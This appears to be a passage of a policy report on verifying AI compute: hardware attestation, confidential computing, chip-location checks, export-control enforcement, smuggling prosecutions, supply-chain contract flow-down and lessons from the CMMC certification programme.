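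The provider must then correct the fault. Another control, A&A-06, requires it to draw up a risk-based plan, track progress and report to those affected. A later auditor examines a sample of these plans to see whether the provider carried them out. The guidelines leave much to professional judgment, and AIS-08 doesn't specify a sample size or pass mark, so one auditor might treat the three old keys as a minor lapse and another as a failure of the whole control.

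### Remote attestation, step by step

Audits are slow because people have to collect and read the evidence. Remote attestation lets a machine produce some of it on request. Suppose a developer in Germany wants to run an encrypted model on a rented server in Osaka, but only if the server has approved software. The process has five steps:

1. The chip maker places a private key inside each chip during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. The chip can sign messages with the private key, and anybody can check the signatures with the public one.
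2. As the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The server stores these measurements where later software can't rewrite them.
3. The developer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the number and its measurements, so the operator can't pass off last month's report as a new one.
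4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA runs a service of this kind for its own chips and calls the lists reference integrity manifests.
5. If everything matches, a key-management system under the developer's control releases the model's decryption key to the protected part of the server. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body that promotes this technology, the system withholds the key if the check fails, which leaves the operator with an encrypted file it cannot read.

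Secure boot blocks software without a valid signature, while measured boot only records what the server loaded and leaves the judgment to somebody else. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) adds in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot only requires a device to protect a public key from being overwritten, but attestation requires it to keep a private key secret. Anyone who extracts that private key can forge reports.

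Whoever maintains the list of approved values has a lot of influence over which servers pass. A firmware update changes the measurements, so uncompromised servers receive no decryption keys until somebody adds the new values. If the list still includes the values for an old version with a known flaw, a server running that version will pass.

The devices in an AI server also have to be checked together, because confirming that a GPU is genuine gives little assurance if an attacker controls the processor that sends it data. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a protected virtual machine and Nvidia's H100 or B200 GPUs in a single procedure.

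### What confidential computing adds on AI chips

Confidential computing protects a model's weights while a chip is using them unencrypted, by running the job in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory other software cannot read. CPUs had these environments first. Extending them to GPUs matters because a running model's weights are held there.

The most direct benefit is protection from the cloud provider. An administrator could normally use the hypervisor, the software that divides a server between customers, to read a customer's memory. A protected virtual machine prevents this. The Confidential Computing Consortium contrasts this protection with contracts and certificates, which it calls "governance assurances not cryptographic guarantees". The contrast is fair for the contents of memory, although the Consortium's members have a commercial interest in selling the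 guarantees.

Attestation can also cover the program inside the protected area, which allows two parties to work together without trusting each other. Ruiloba Portilla gives the example of an outside evaluator who tests a model without seeing its weights. He also describes a proposal in which chips hash and sign the weights at random times during training. The developer could later give an inspector a record of the training, and the inspector could rerun parts of the training to check that the hashes match.

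Because confidential computing also hides misuse, a provider might require the customer to run a small monitoring program inside the protected area. The program could be limited to reporting whether the job is training a model or answering users, and attestation would show that the customer had not removed it. Both sides would first need to agree on the code. An independent auditor could read it and sign its hash, several reviewers inside the company could sign it together, or trusted software could review it in another protected area. Auditors are slow, and with company reviewers, outsiders would still have to trust the company.

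The consortium concedes that none of this prevents distillation from a model's ordinary answers. Ruiloba Portilla adds that using protected areas to verify workloads may require too much extra computing to be practical at scale.

### Joining devices, cameras and access logs

A chip's attestation does not record who has opened the server's case. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025), who works on compute policy at IAPS, proposes closing this gap by extending the existing patchwork of device attestations to a whole data centre. Operators would combine these attestations with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access and with access controls that outsiders could verify.

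Auditors can check for tampering remotely by comparing device reports with door logs and camera footage. For example, an auditor in London might want to know whether anybody interfered with a rack in Osaka over a weekend. The devices in the rack send signed reports every hour, all with approved measurements. The door log shows one entry, at 02:10 on Sunday, and camera footage from that time shows two technicians replacing a fan. If one device had gone silent at 02:15 and a different one had responded at 02:40, the auditor would know to investigate that period. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to defeat the chip, the door and the camera, and make their records consistent.

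The operator could still edit a log afterwards unless the system prevents it. One solution is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new entry and send the newest hash to the auditor every day. If someone then deletes the entry for 02:10, the later hashes no longer match.

Ruiloba Portilla, whose research Aarne supervised, describes a cheaper way to verify records of what the servers computed than protecting every machine. The operator keeps ordinary logs, and a separate protected cluster repeats a random sample of the recorded jobs to see whether the results match. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 records has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the chance is below 1%. The method therefore suits violations that take up a noticeable share of a data centre's work, such as a secret training run. It can't detect jobs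 missing from the log, so the verifier needs other evidence that the log is complete.

Aarne's plan would give outsiders much more recent and complete evidence than an annual audit, but he acknowledges that it still needs research and precise standards. Governments can't require it until those standards exist. Cameras are also a practical problem, because the operators with the most to protect may be the least willing to let a foreign auditor look inside.

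### What operators can buy today

| Technique | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation of single GPUs, and of processor and GPUs together | Available |
| Confidential computing on GPUs, with keys released after attestation | Available |
| Monitoring of many GPUs in one service | Available; Nvidia's covers over 100,000 |
| Estimating a chip's country from signal delay | Working demonstrations; no published test on a global scale |
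| One attestation format for all chip makers | Missing; the Confidential Computing Consortium wants research on it |
| Proof of how a developer trained a large model | Research |
| Evidence from a whole data centre, including cameras | Proposal |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work and resist tampering by their owner | Research |

An operator can already prove which chips it has and what software those chips loaded, but it can't yet buy a system that proves what a customer did with them, for example over 90 days on 4,000 chips.

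### How signal delay bounds a chip's location

Export rules depend on a chip's location, which attestation alone does not establish. The usual proposal is to combine attestation with a timing measurement. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes a network of "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with its own key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes.

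No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The chip's distance is therefore at most half the total time multiplied by that speed. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 6 milliseconds:

- The signal spent at most 3 milliseconds travelling in each direction.
- The chip is at most 3 × 300 = 900 kilometres from Singapore.
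- Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

The chip can't be in Shenzhen. Light in an optical cable travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the true distance is probably less than 600 kilometres, but a verifier should use the speed of light in a vacuum because some radio links come close to it.

Indirect cables and slow equipment delay a chip's replies, which can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler who moves a chip to Shenzhen can't hide the move by leaving a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward messages, because the messages still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. To cheat, the smuggler would need the chip's private key, so that the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the replies itself.

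A slow reply is much less informative. A delay of 40 milliseconds means only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, a range that covers all of China, and a busy network may have caused the delay. Verifiers therefore have to repeat the test and use the fastest result. The method is also too coarse near borders. A landmark in Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand, is less than 400 kilometres from China, so even a delay of 3 milliseconds would not show which country the chip was in.

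Smuggled chips usually won't respond to location checks based on signal timing, since nobody has to connect them to the internet. If 3,000 chips reached a Malaysian data centre and only 2,940 respond in a given month, inspectors have to find out whether the other 60 are broken, in storage or smuggled to China. Chips at highly secure sites with no outside connections can't respond either. Both cases call for an inspection, so signal timing mostly helps inspectors choose which sites to visit.

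### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters reported in 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Google was already tracking the location of its own AI chips for security. Nvidia then developed an optional program that uses attestation data and the delay of messages to Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a GPU is in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

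The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. A small program on each server sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Converge Digest (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence is free and supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool is meant to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The company was under pressure because its chief executive was about to testify to Congress about chips reaching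 China.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced neither a start date nor the exact method for checking locations, and that the tool's attestation feature works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A data centre full of H100s would therefore provide weaker evidence through this tool, although Intel's service can attest those chips. One very large training run may use at least as many GPUs as the 100,000 covered so far.

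The requirement may spread quickly anyway if it helps companies get chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the new export rules may slow business with properly vetted customers, but says he would readily adopt the tool if it helped win approvals.

### The Chip Security Act

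Congress may soon require some form of tracking. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of further security features, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised version on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that implementing the bill would cost the government $12 million by 2031, if Congress provides the money.

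The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. "Company attestations" presumably means statements signed by the company, the weakest kind of evidence, rather than reports signed by a device.

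The bill could therefore become law without any chip having to send a signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator could know the date and move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. An operator with 60 missing chips might borrow replacements for the day, unless the inspector compares serial numbers or has each chip sign a message. The Commerce Department could solve this in its own rules by requiring unannounced visits.

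The semiconductor industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, notes that prototypes already work on H100s. It says trade associations' demand for global-scale tests before any requirement is a trap, because nobody will run such a test without a requirement. Nvidia's plan for Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Tracking has not yet been tested against determined smugglers.

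Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 3 December 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act. Both chambers still have to vote, but the Chip Security Act will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. If the president signs the defence act in December 2026 and the final text keeps the one-year limit, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

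### Physical attacks, the chip maker and the customer's purpose

Researchers have repeatedly broken hardware protections. In some published attacks, someone with physical access to a server read protected memory or recovered the keys used to sign attestations. Software updates can't always fix such flaws, because part of the design is fixed in the silicon.

Chip makers don't claim that their products resist such attacks, and generally reply that the operator should guard the server hall. That is reasonable for a developer renting from a reputable cloud provider, which doesn't want to attack its own machines. It doesn't work for export controls, because the operator may be trying to deceive the verifier and can take its own servers apart at leisure. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the current technology needs hardening before governments rely on it for export enforcement.

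Nvidia has also argued that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but replies that the hardware would take much more research. It adds that anyone hiding a large data centre would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. This argument is convincing if faking each chip's location takes real effort, but a flaw that let smugglers fake them all with one program would remove most of the deterrent.

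Attestation also moves trust from the operator to the chip maker. Nvidia makes the chips, publishes the approved measurements, runs a verification service and will collect evidence about customers it wants to sell more chips to. A dishonest employee or a stolen signing key could let machines pass verification when they should fail. Independent verifiers would help, but they would still depend on the keys Nvidia puts in its chips.

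Attestation can show that a particular program is running, but no improvement in the hardware would reveal a customer's purpose. The provider still has to find out who ordered the work and why. A data centre in Osaka could have genuine chips, approved firmware and a signal delay that puts it within 300 kilometres of its expected location, and still be training a model for a restricted-country company using a Singaporean name. Even if the protected program is exactly the one the customer declared, the customer could use the finished model for something else.

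## Enforcing the standards across suppliers, resellers and borders

Several companies, often in different countries, usually stand between the firm that builds a server and the person who uses it. A rule that binds one of them has little effect unless the others pass on what they know.

### Where a chain of five companies loses information

Suppose a server maker in California sells 100 servers to a leasing firm in Tokyo. The firm leases them to a cloud provider, which installs them in a landlord's data centre in Osaka. The provider rents half the servers to a reseller, which sells computing time to companies across Asia.

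| Company | What it knows about the real user | What it knows about the firmware | What it knows about an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | The leasing firm, and whoever the leasing firm named in the order | The version it shipped | Little, unless somebody sends a machine back |
| Leasing firm | The cloud provider, which pays the rent | Nothing, because it can't log in | Little, until a payment or a stock check fails |
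| Landlord | Its tenant, but often not the tenant's customers | Nothing | Who came through the doors, and any change in power use |
| Cloud provider | The reseller's account | The version now running | Unusual traffic, but not whose job caused it |
| Reseller | The names its customers gave | Whatever the cloud provider tells it | Its customers' complaints |

Under US rules, the server maker, as the exporter, has to find out who will use the machines, but only the reseller deals with the real user. When asked, the leasing firm truthfully names the cloud provider and the cloud provider truthfully names the reseller, so the server maker still doesn't learn who the user is.

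Firmware warnings have to go in the opposite direction. Suppose the server maker finds a flaw in the baseboard management controller and writes to the registered owner, which is the leasing firm. The leasing firm has no access to the machines and may not forward the warning, leaving the cloud provider running the flawed firmware. The server maker could avoid this by registering the operator as well as the owner.

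The landlord of a data center and the cloud provider renting it may each hold half of the evidence of a security incident. The landlord's guards might log a stranger at a rack at 03:00, and the cloud provider might see a server there restart at 03:05. Neither event looks serious alone. If the lease only requires the landlord to report fires and power cuts, nobody will connect the two.

Data center landlords may have the most to learn about US export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) observes that companies that only host their tenants' servers may have assumed the controls did not apply to them. But they can be liable if restricted chips or sanctioned users are in the building, even through a sub-tenant. The law firm advises landlords to know which GPUs they host, who owns them, and who uses them and why.

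### Passing duties on by contract

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it, so the server maker in this example can sue the leasing firm but not the reseller. Companies therefore pass duties along a chain by copying clauses from one contract into the next, a practice called flow-down. Four contracts connect the server maker to the user. If each has a 90% chance of containing a working version of a clause, the clause reaches the user in about 66% of such chains.

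A warranty is a promise that a statement is true. For example, the leasing firm might promise the server maker that no restricted-country company will use the servers. The leasing firm has to rely on what the cloud provider has told it, so its lawyers will add "to the best of our knowledge". The cloud provider will add the same words about the reseller. If the promise is false, the server maker may be able to claim money from the leasing firm, but the leasing firm still can't identify who has been using the chips.

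Resale bans weaken along the supply chain because the companies further down it earn their revenue by leasing out servers or selling time on them. A leasing firm needs an exception to the ban to lease out its servers, and a reseller needs one to sell time on them. A ban on reselling hardware may also not cover the sale of computing hours. If the leasing firm goes bankrupt, whoever buys the servers from its administrator will not have agreed to the ban.

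An audit right lets the server maker read the leasing firm's files, which contain leases and invoices but no list of users. The server maker can inspect the reseller only if every contract between them extends the audit right to companies higher up the supply chain. Resellers have good reason to refuse, since a supplier that sees their customer list could sell to those customers directly.

The value of a right to terminate depends on what the company holding it supplies. A cloud provider can close a reseller's account within minutes. A data center landlord can cut the power, but this would also interrupt service for the cloud provider's other customers. A server maker can refuse further deliveries and repairs, but the servers it has already sold will keep running.

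Each company that passes on an incident report can add a delay. If every contract allows 72 hours to pass on a report, and the reseller discovers a break-in on 1 March, the server maker may not hear about it until 10 March. A clause requiring the reseller to notify every company above it directly would cut the delay to three days. The reseller would then need contacts at firms it has never dealt with, and would have to admit the break-in to all of them.

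### Documented diversion cases

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* names the defendants as co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, the scheme began in about October 2023.

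A physical inspection failed to detect the diversion. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to false documents and dummy servers staged to mislead inspectors. The Indian Express reports that Sun helped set up the dummies in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see servers that were supposedly in storage. The real servers had already gone to China. Comparing serial numbers inside the machines would probably have exposed the dummies.

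Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when the charges were announced. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men. If the allegations are true, the case is a problem for any system that relies on suppliers to screen buyers, because some of the people selling the servers helped hide their destination.

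In the second case, officers arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small Californian company called Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, he and others gave US manufacturers documents that misstated the servers' destination. The servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, for which exporters did not then need a licence, and from there to China.

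One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers with eight H100 chips each, for a total of about $7.6 million. That is 216 chips, or 3.4 million TPP. The whole $300 million would buy about 40 such orders. A single order of this size would not stand out among a manufacturer's sales, and if Lui spread the orders over several manufacturers, none of them could see the total. BIS might have seen it if all the manufacturers had reported their sales, as the November 2026 rule now requires for some shipments.

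Lui faces three counts, including conspiracy to commit money laundering, and up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. No court has yet ruled on his guilt. The article also reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China.

In a third US case, the Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 that involve the same route, shell companies and false paperwork.

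Exporters now need licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so an official would see such orders before shipment. This should deter careless smugglers, but an official who sees only the paperwork may be fooled by the same forged documents as the manufacturers were. Neither The Indian Express nor NDTV Profit reports what first alerted the investigators, so the two cases show which checks failed but not which ones work.

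### CMMC as a test of standards at scale

Nobody has yet run a security standard across the whole compute supply chain. The closest large test is the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which is meant to confirm that military suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified information. About 200,000 companies supply the department, and roughly three-quarters of them are small, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

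#### What self-assessment produced

The department has required contractors that handle this information to meet 110 security requirements since 2016, and for years it mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*, Jacob Hill of Summit Seven, a company that works on CMMC, says government assessors have visited contractors that reported high scores (110 is perfect) and found those scores to be at least 100 points too high.

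The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC's assessors, admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the government assessment that followed. It explains that IT staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure. Hill and the Cyber AB both have an interest in outside assessment, but the inspector general did not, and his finding supports the same conclusion.

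False reports can be expensive. In November 2026, two related aerospace suppliers, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for cheating the government. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations included inaccurate assessments, missing security plans, and storing sensitive files with an outside cloud provider that the companies had not checked properly. The government did not identify any data theft. The allegations covered a period that began in January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement.

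#### Outside assessment and its cost

The department created CMMC in 2020 to verify what contractors claimed, and simplified it in 2021. It now has three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 requirements, and the company assesses itself every year.
- Level 2 has the full 110. Companies with defence-related information need an accredited outside assessor every three years, while others may assess themselves.
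- Level 3 adds 24 requirements against the most capable attackers, and government staff carry out the assessment.

The department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Preparing for one can cost more than the assessment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a company with five employees received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, a Level 2 assessment and any repairs. The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of the assessor firms are small businesses and have met the same 110 requirements, but those firms sell cybersecurity, so they already had the necessary skills.

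The burden on compute providers would vary even more. A provider that rents out 2,000 H100s at $2 an hour earns up to $35 million a year, so a $200,000 assessment would cost about 0.6% of its annual revenue. For a reseller with 50 chips, the same assessment would cost 23%.

#### The supply of assessors

In December 2025, CMMC had 92 authorised assessor firms and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO. By August 2026, the Cyber AB counted over 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had a Level 2 certificate. *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026), published by the IT services company Infonaligy, puts the number of contractors that need one at about 76,600. On these figures, fewer than 3% were certified three months before the deadline.

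A three-year cycle would require about 25,500 assessments a year. If each took three assessors, each of the 1,100 assessors would have to work on about 70 a year. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck*, also from a vendor, argues that the real shortage is of contractors ready for assessment. It estimates that assessors could have done 1,496 assessments in one month but used only 8% of that capacity. Both shortages can exist at once, because even at full capacity assessors would complete only about 18,000 assessments a year.

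GAO found that the department had not planned for a shortage of assessors. Officials intended to grant waivers if necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the assessments.

#### The suspension

Outside assessment was due to become a general condition of new contracts from 10 November 2026. On 13 July, the department suspended the requirement for a review, arguing that costs were driving small and innovative companies away. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) notes that CMMC had been delayed and redesigned before, but the department had never paused a scheduled phase after the revised programme entered contracts.

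The 110 requirements still apply, and contractors again assess themselves, with some checks by government staff. The department received over 1,100 responses to its review, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half supported the pause. On 3 September, the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force in late November.

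MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey by Redspin, an assessor firm, in which 76.6% of subcontractors had heard nothing about the pause from their main contractor. Only 10.6% said that their main contractor had paused its own requirements. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) notes that a subcontract may still require an outside assessment after the government has dropped it. Flow-down can therefore leave suppliers with outdated duties, as well as fail to pass on current ones.

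Outside assessment can find problems, but CMMC ran into trouble because the department applied one expensive check to tens of thousands of companies, many of them small, before there were enough assessors. A compute standard limited to large clusters would cover far fewer companies, but it could run into the same trouble if it included every reseller.

### When national laws conflict

US export controls apply to a chip wherever it goes and, according to Greenberg Traurig, "in perpetuity". A foreign data centre that knowingly buys chips exported without the necessary licence therefore breaks US law, even if the chips were already abroad. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the company from buying American goods, which may be the worse punishment for a cloud provider. These penalties give the US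 government leverage over companies that signed no contract with the server maker, but those companies also have to obey the law where they operate.

European data-protection law can limit what cloud providers disclose about their customers. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data has no force on its own unless it rests on an international agreement. A customer's headquarters and parent company are not normally personal data, but its owner's passport number is. A German cloud provider could therefore tell its server supplier which companies own a customer and keep the identity documents itself. This is enough to check an honest corporate group but does little to expose a front company, because a supplier would look for the hidden owner in those documents.

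Chinese law creates a harder conflict. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. If the reseller in the example keeps its customer files in Shanghai, it may break Chinese law by sending them to BIS, but if it doesn't answer BIS, its supplier may lose access to chips. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A cloud provider operating in both China and the United States could therefore face a penalty whichever country's law it follows.

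Governments also limit foreign inspections on their territory. US officials have no right to enter a data centre in Osaka or Kuala Lumpur unless the host country allows it. Private auditors can face legal limits too. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to perform official acts for a foreign state in Switzerland without permission, and it can apply to private individuals who gather evidence for foreign proceedings.

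BIS puts pressure on companies when their government blocks a visit. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the much stricter Entity List. These penalties fall on the company, which may have had no say in its government's decision.

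### The regulator's own capacity

Enforcing a rule also requires officials to read applications and visit sites. Dennis contrasts the large sums in the smuggling cases with the budget of the agency that polices the route, which he says runs on "a fraction of the money". BIS was struggling with its workload before the latest rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had left thousands of licence applications stuck.

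The November 2026 rule adds to this work. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any recipient in about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve restricted-country companies at scale have 90 days to obtain one. Suppose 300 of them apply and each case takes an official 40 hours. With about 60 eight-hour working days in that period, BIS would need 25 officials working on these cases full-time.

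Site visits may be easier to staff. If two inspectors need a week for each data centre, including travel and the report, they can visit about 45 in a year. One pair would take about nine years to cover 400 sites, and nine pairs could visit them all annually. The Cyber AB considers it infeasible for the Defense Department to inspect tens of thousands of suppliers itself, but 18 inspectors for a few hundred large data centres would be affordable. It would be harder to get permission from host governments and to train inspectors to recognise a dummy server.

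An understaffed regulator might save time by refusing fewer applications or asking fewer questions, and its statistics would not show either shortcut as a failure. It could also let applications pile up. Delay does not let dangerous orders through, but it harms honest buyers and gives them a reason to consider buying Chinese chips.

### Comparing the remedies

#### Mutual recognition of audits

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts an audit that a company has already passed for someone else. The Cyber AB suggests that the Defense Department could accept ISO 27001 certificates and properly scoped SOC 2 Type II reports from some cloud providers. Schellman, which assesses companies against more than 90 frameworks, also calls for less duplicate proof in its *CMMC RFI Response* (2026). The department has already moved in this direction in accounting. A September 2026 memo directs it to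 accept certification by independent accountants in place of its own reviews of contractors' business systems, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026).

Recognition saves money and eases the conflict over inspections, since a Japanese auditor can enter the data centre in Osaka without offending the Japanese government. But two audits with similar names can cover different things. An ISO 27001 certificate might not cover model weights or a customer's owners at all. CMMC already recognises some FedRAMP security approvals for cloud services, but contractors have to work out for themselves whether a supplier counts as a cloud provider and whether its approval is still valid. Companies may also choose the most lenient auditor if every certificate counts equally. It would be safer to recognise individual controls, such as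 guarded doors or staff vetting, and test the missing ones separately.

#### One baseline with higher tiers

A common baseline sets the minimum for every supplier, and higher tiers limit the expensive measures to the companies that need them. CMMC's Level 1 has less than a seventh as many requirements as Level 2, so a firm with little to protect can avoid most of the cost.

A company's tier then determines which requirements it must meet. Small contractors told Congress in November 2026 that customers mark too much information as sensitive, which forces whole systems into the costlier tier. A witness quoted by MeriTalk said the CMMC task force also concluded that clearer marking was the best way to reduce the number of companies affected. Cloud providers could also have trouble assigning the right tier, because they can't see whether a customer's file is a valuable model or a student's experiment.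 A tier based on chip count is easier to apply but misses small sites that hold complete copies of a model's weights.

Common baselines also go out of date. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of NIST's security requirements, although NIST published a new one in May 2024. GAO reports that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year once the new rules are final.

#### Liability for suppliers

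A server maker that must pay when its machines end up with a prohibited user has a reason to check where they go after the first customer. By Greenberg Traurig's figures, a violation involving Lui's $7.6 million order could bring a civil penalty of up to $15.2 million. Most such penalties do not require proof that the company knew it was breaking the law.

That strictness also draws the main objection. A server maker deceived by good forgeries would be as liable as one that never checked, so its safest response would be to refuse small or unfamiliar customers. Some sellers of Nvidia chips already refuse cloud providers with any Chinese clients. Liability works better if the penalty depends on the checks a supplier could reasonably have made. The server maker would then be penalized for accepting an address that doesn't exist, but not for missing a user hidden behind the leasing firm, the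 cloud provider and the reseller.

#### Safe harbours for companies that report themselves

Under a safe harbour, a company that quickly reports its own violation and repairs the damage receives a reduced penalty or none. Regulators learn of problems they would otherwise have missed, and a reseller that discovers a front company among its customers has less reason to keep quiet. US authorities already treat voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency, but companies can't be sure how much it will reduce their penalty.

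The penalty discount has to be large enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Suppose a violation carries a $10 million penalty and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that BIS will find it. Staying silent has an expected cost of $2 million, while disclosing costs $5 million if it only halves the penalty. For disclosure to cost less, the discount would have to exceed 80%, or the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50%. A generous safe harbour can therefore partly make up for weak inspection, but critics can fairly reply that it lets companies profit from a sale and then pay only a small penalty. Requiring them to give up the profit, and excluding deliberate violations, would answer most of this objection.

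#### Help for small providers

Small companies can get help with CMMC from several public programmes. According to GAO, Project Spectrum, a free advice service, had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, and the National Security Agency offers defence contractors free tools that scan their networks for weaknesses. Industry representatives told GAO that such help was generally useful. The department's mentoring scheme offers more intensive support but had only 65 pairs of companies, or about one for every 2,300 small suppliers.

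Witnesses at the November hearing proposed shared secure environments where small suppliers could work with sensitive data without building their own systems. A similar arrangement for compute would let a reseller run its service inside a large provider's audited platform. This would cost the reseller far less than its own audit and would keep usage records in one place. However, the reseller would depend on a company that competes for the same customers, and a single break-in could affect every small provider on the platform. The reseller would still have to screen its own customers, since the large provider does not know who they are.
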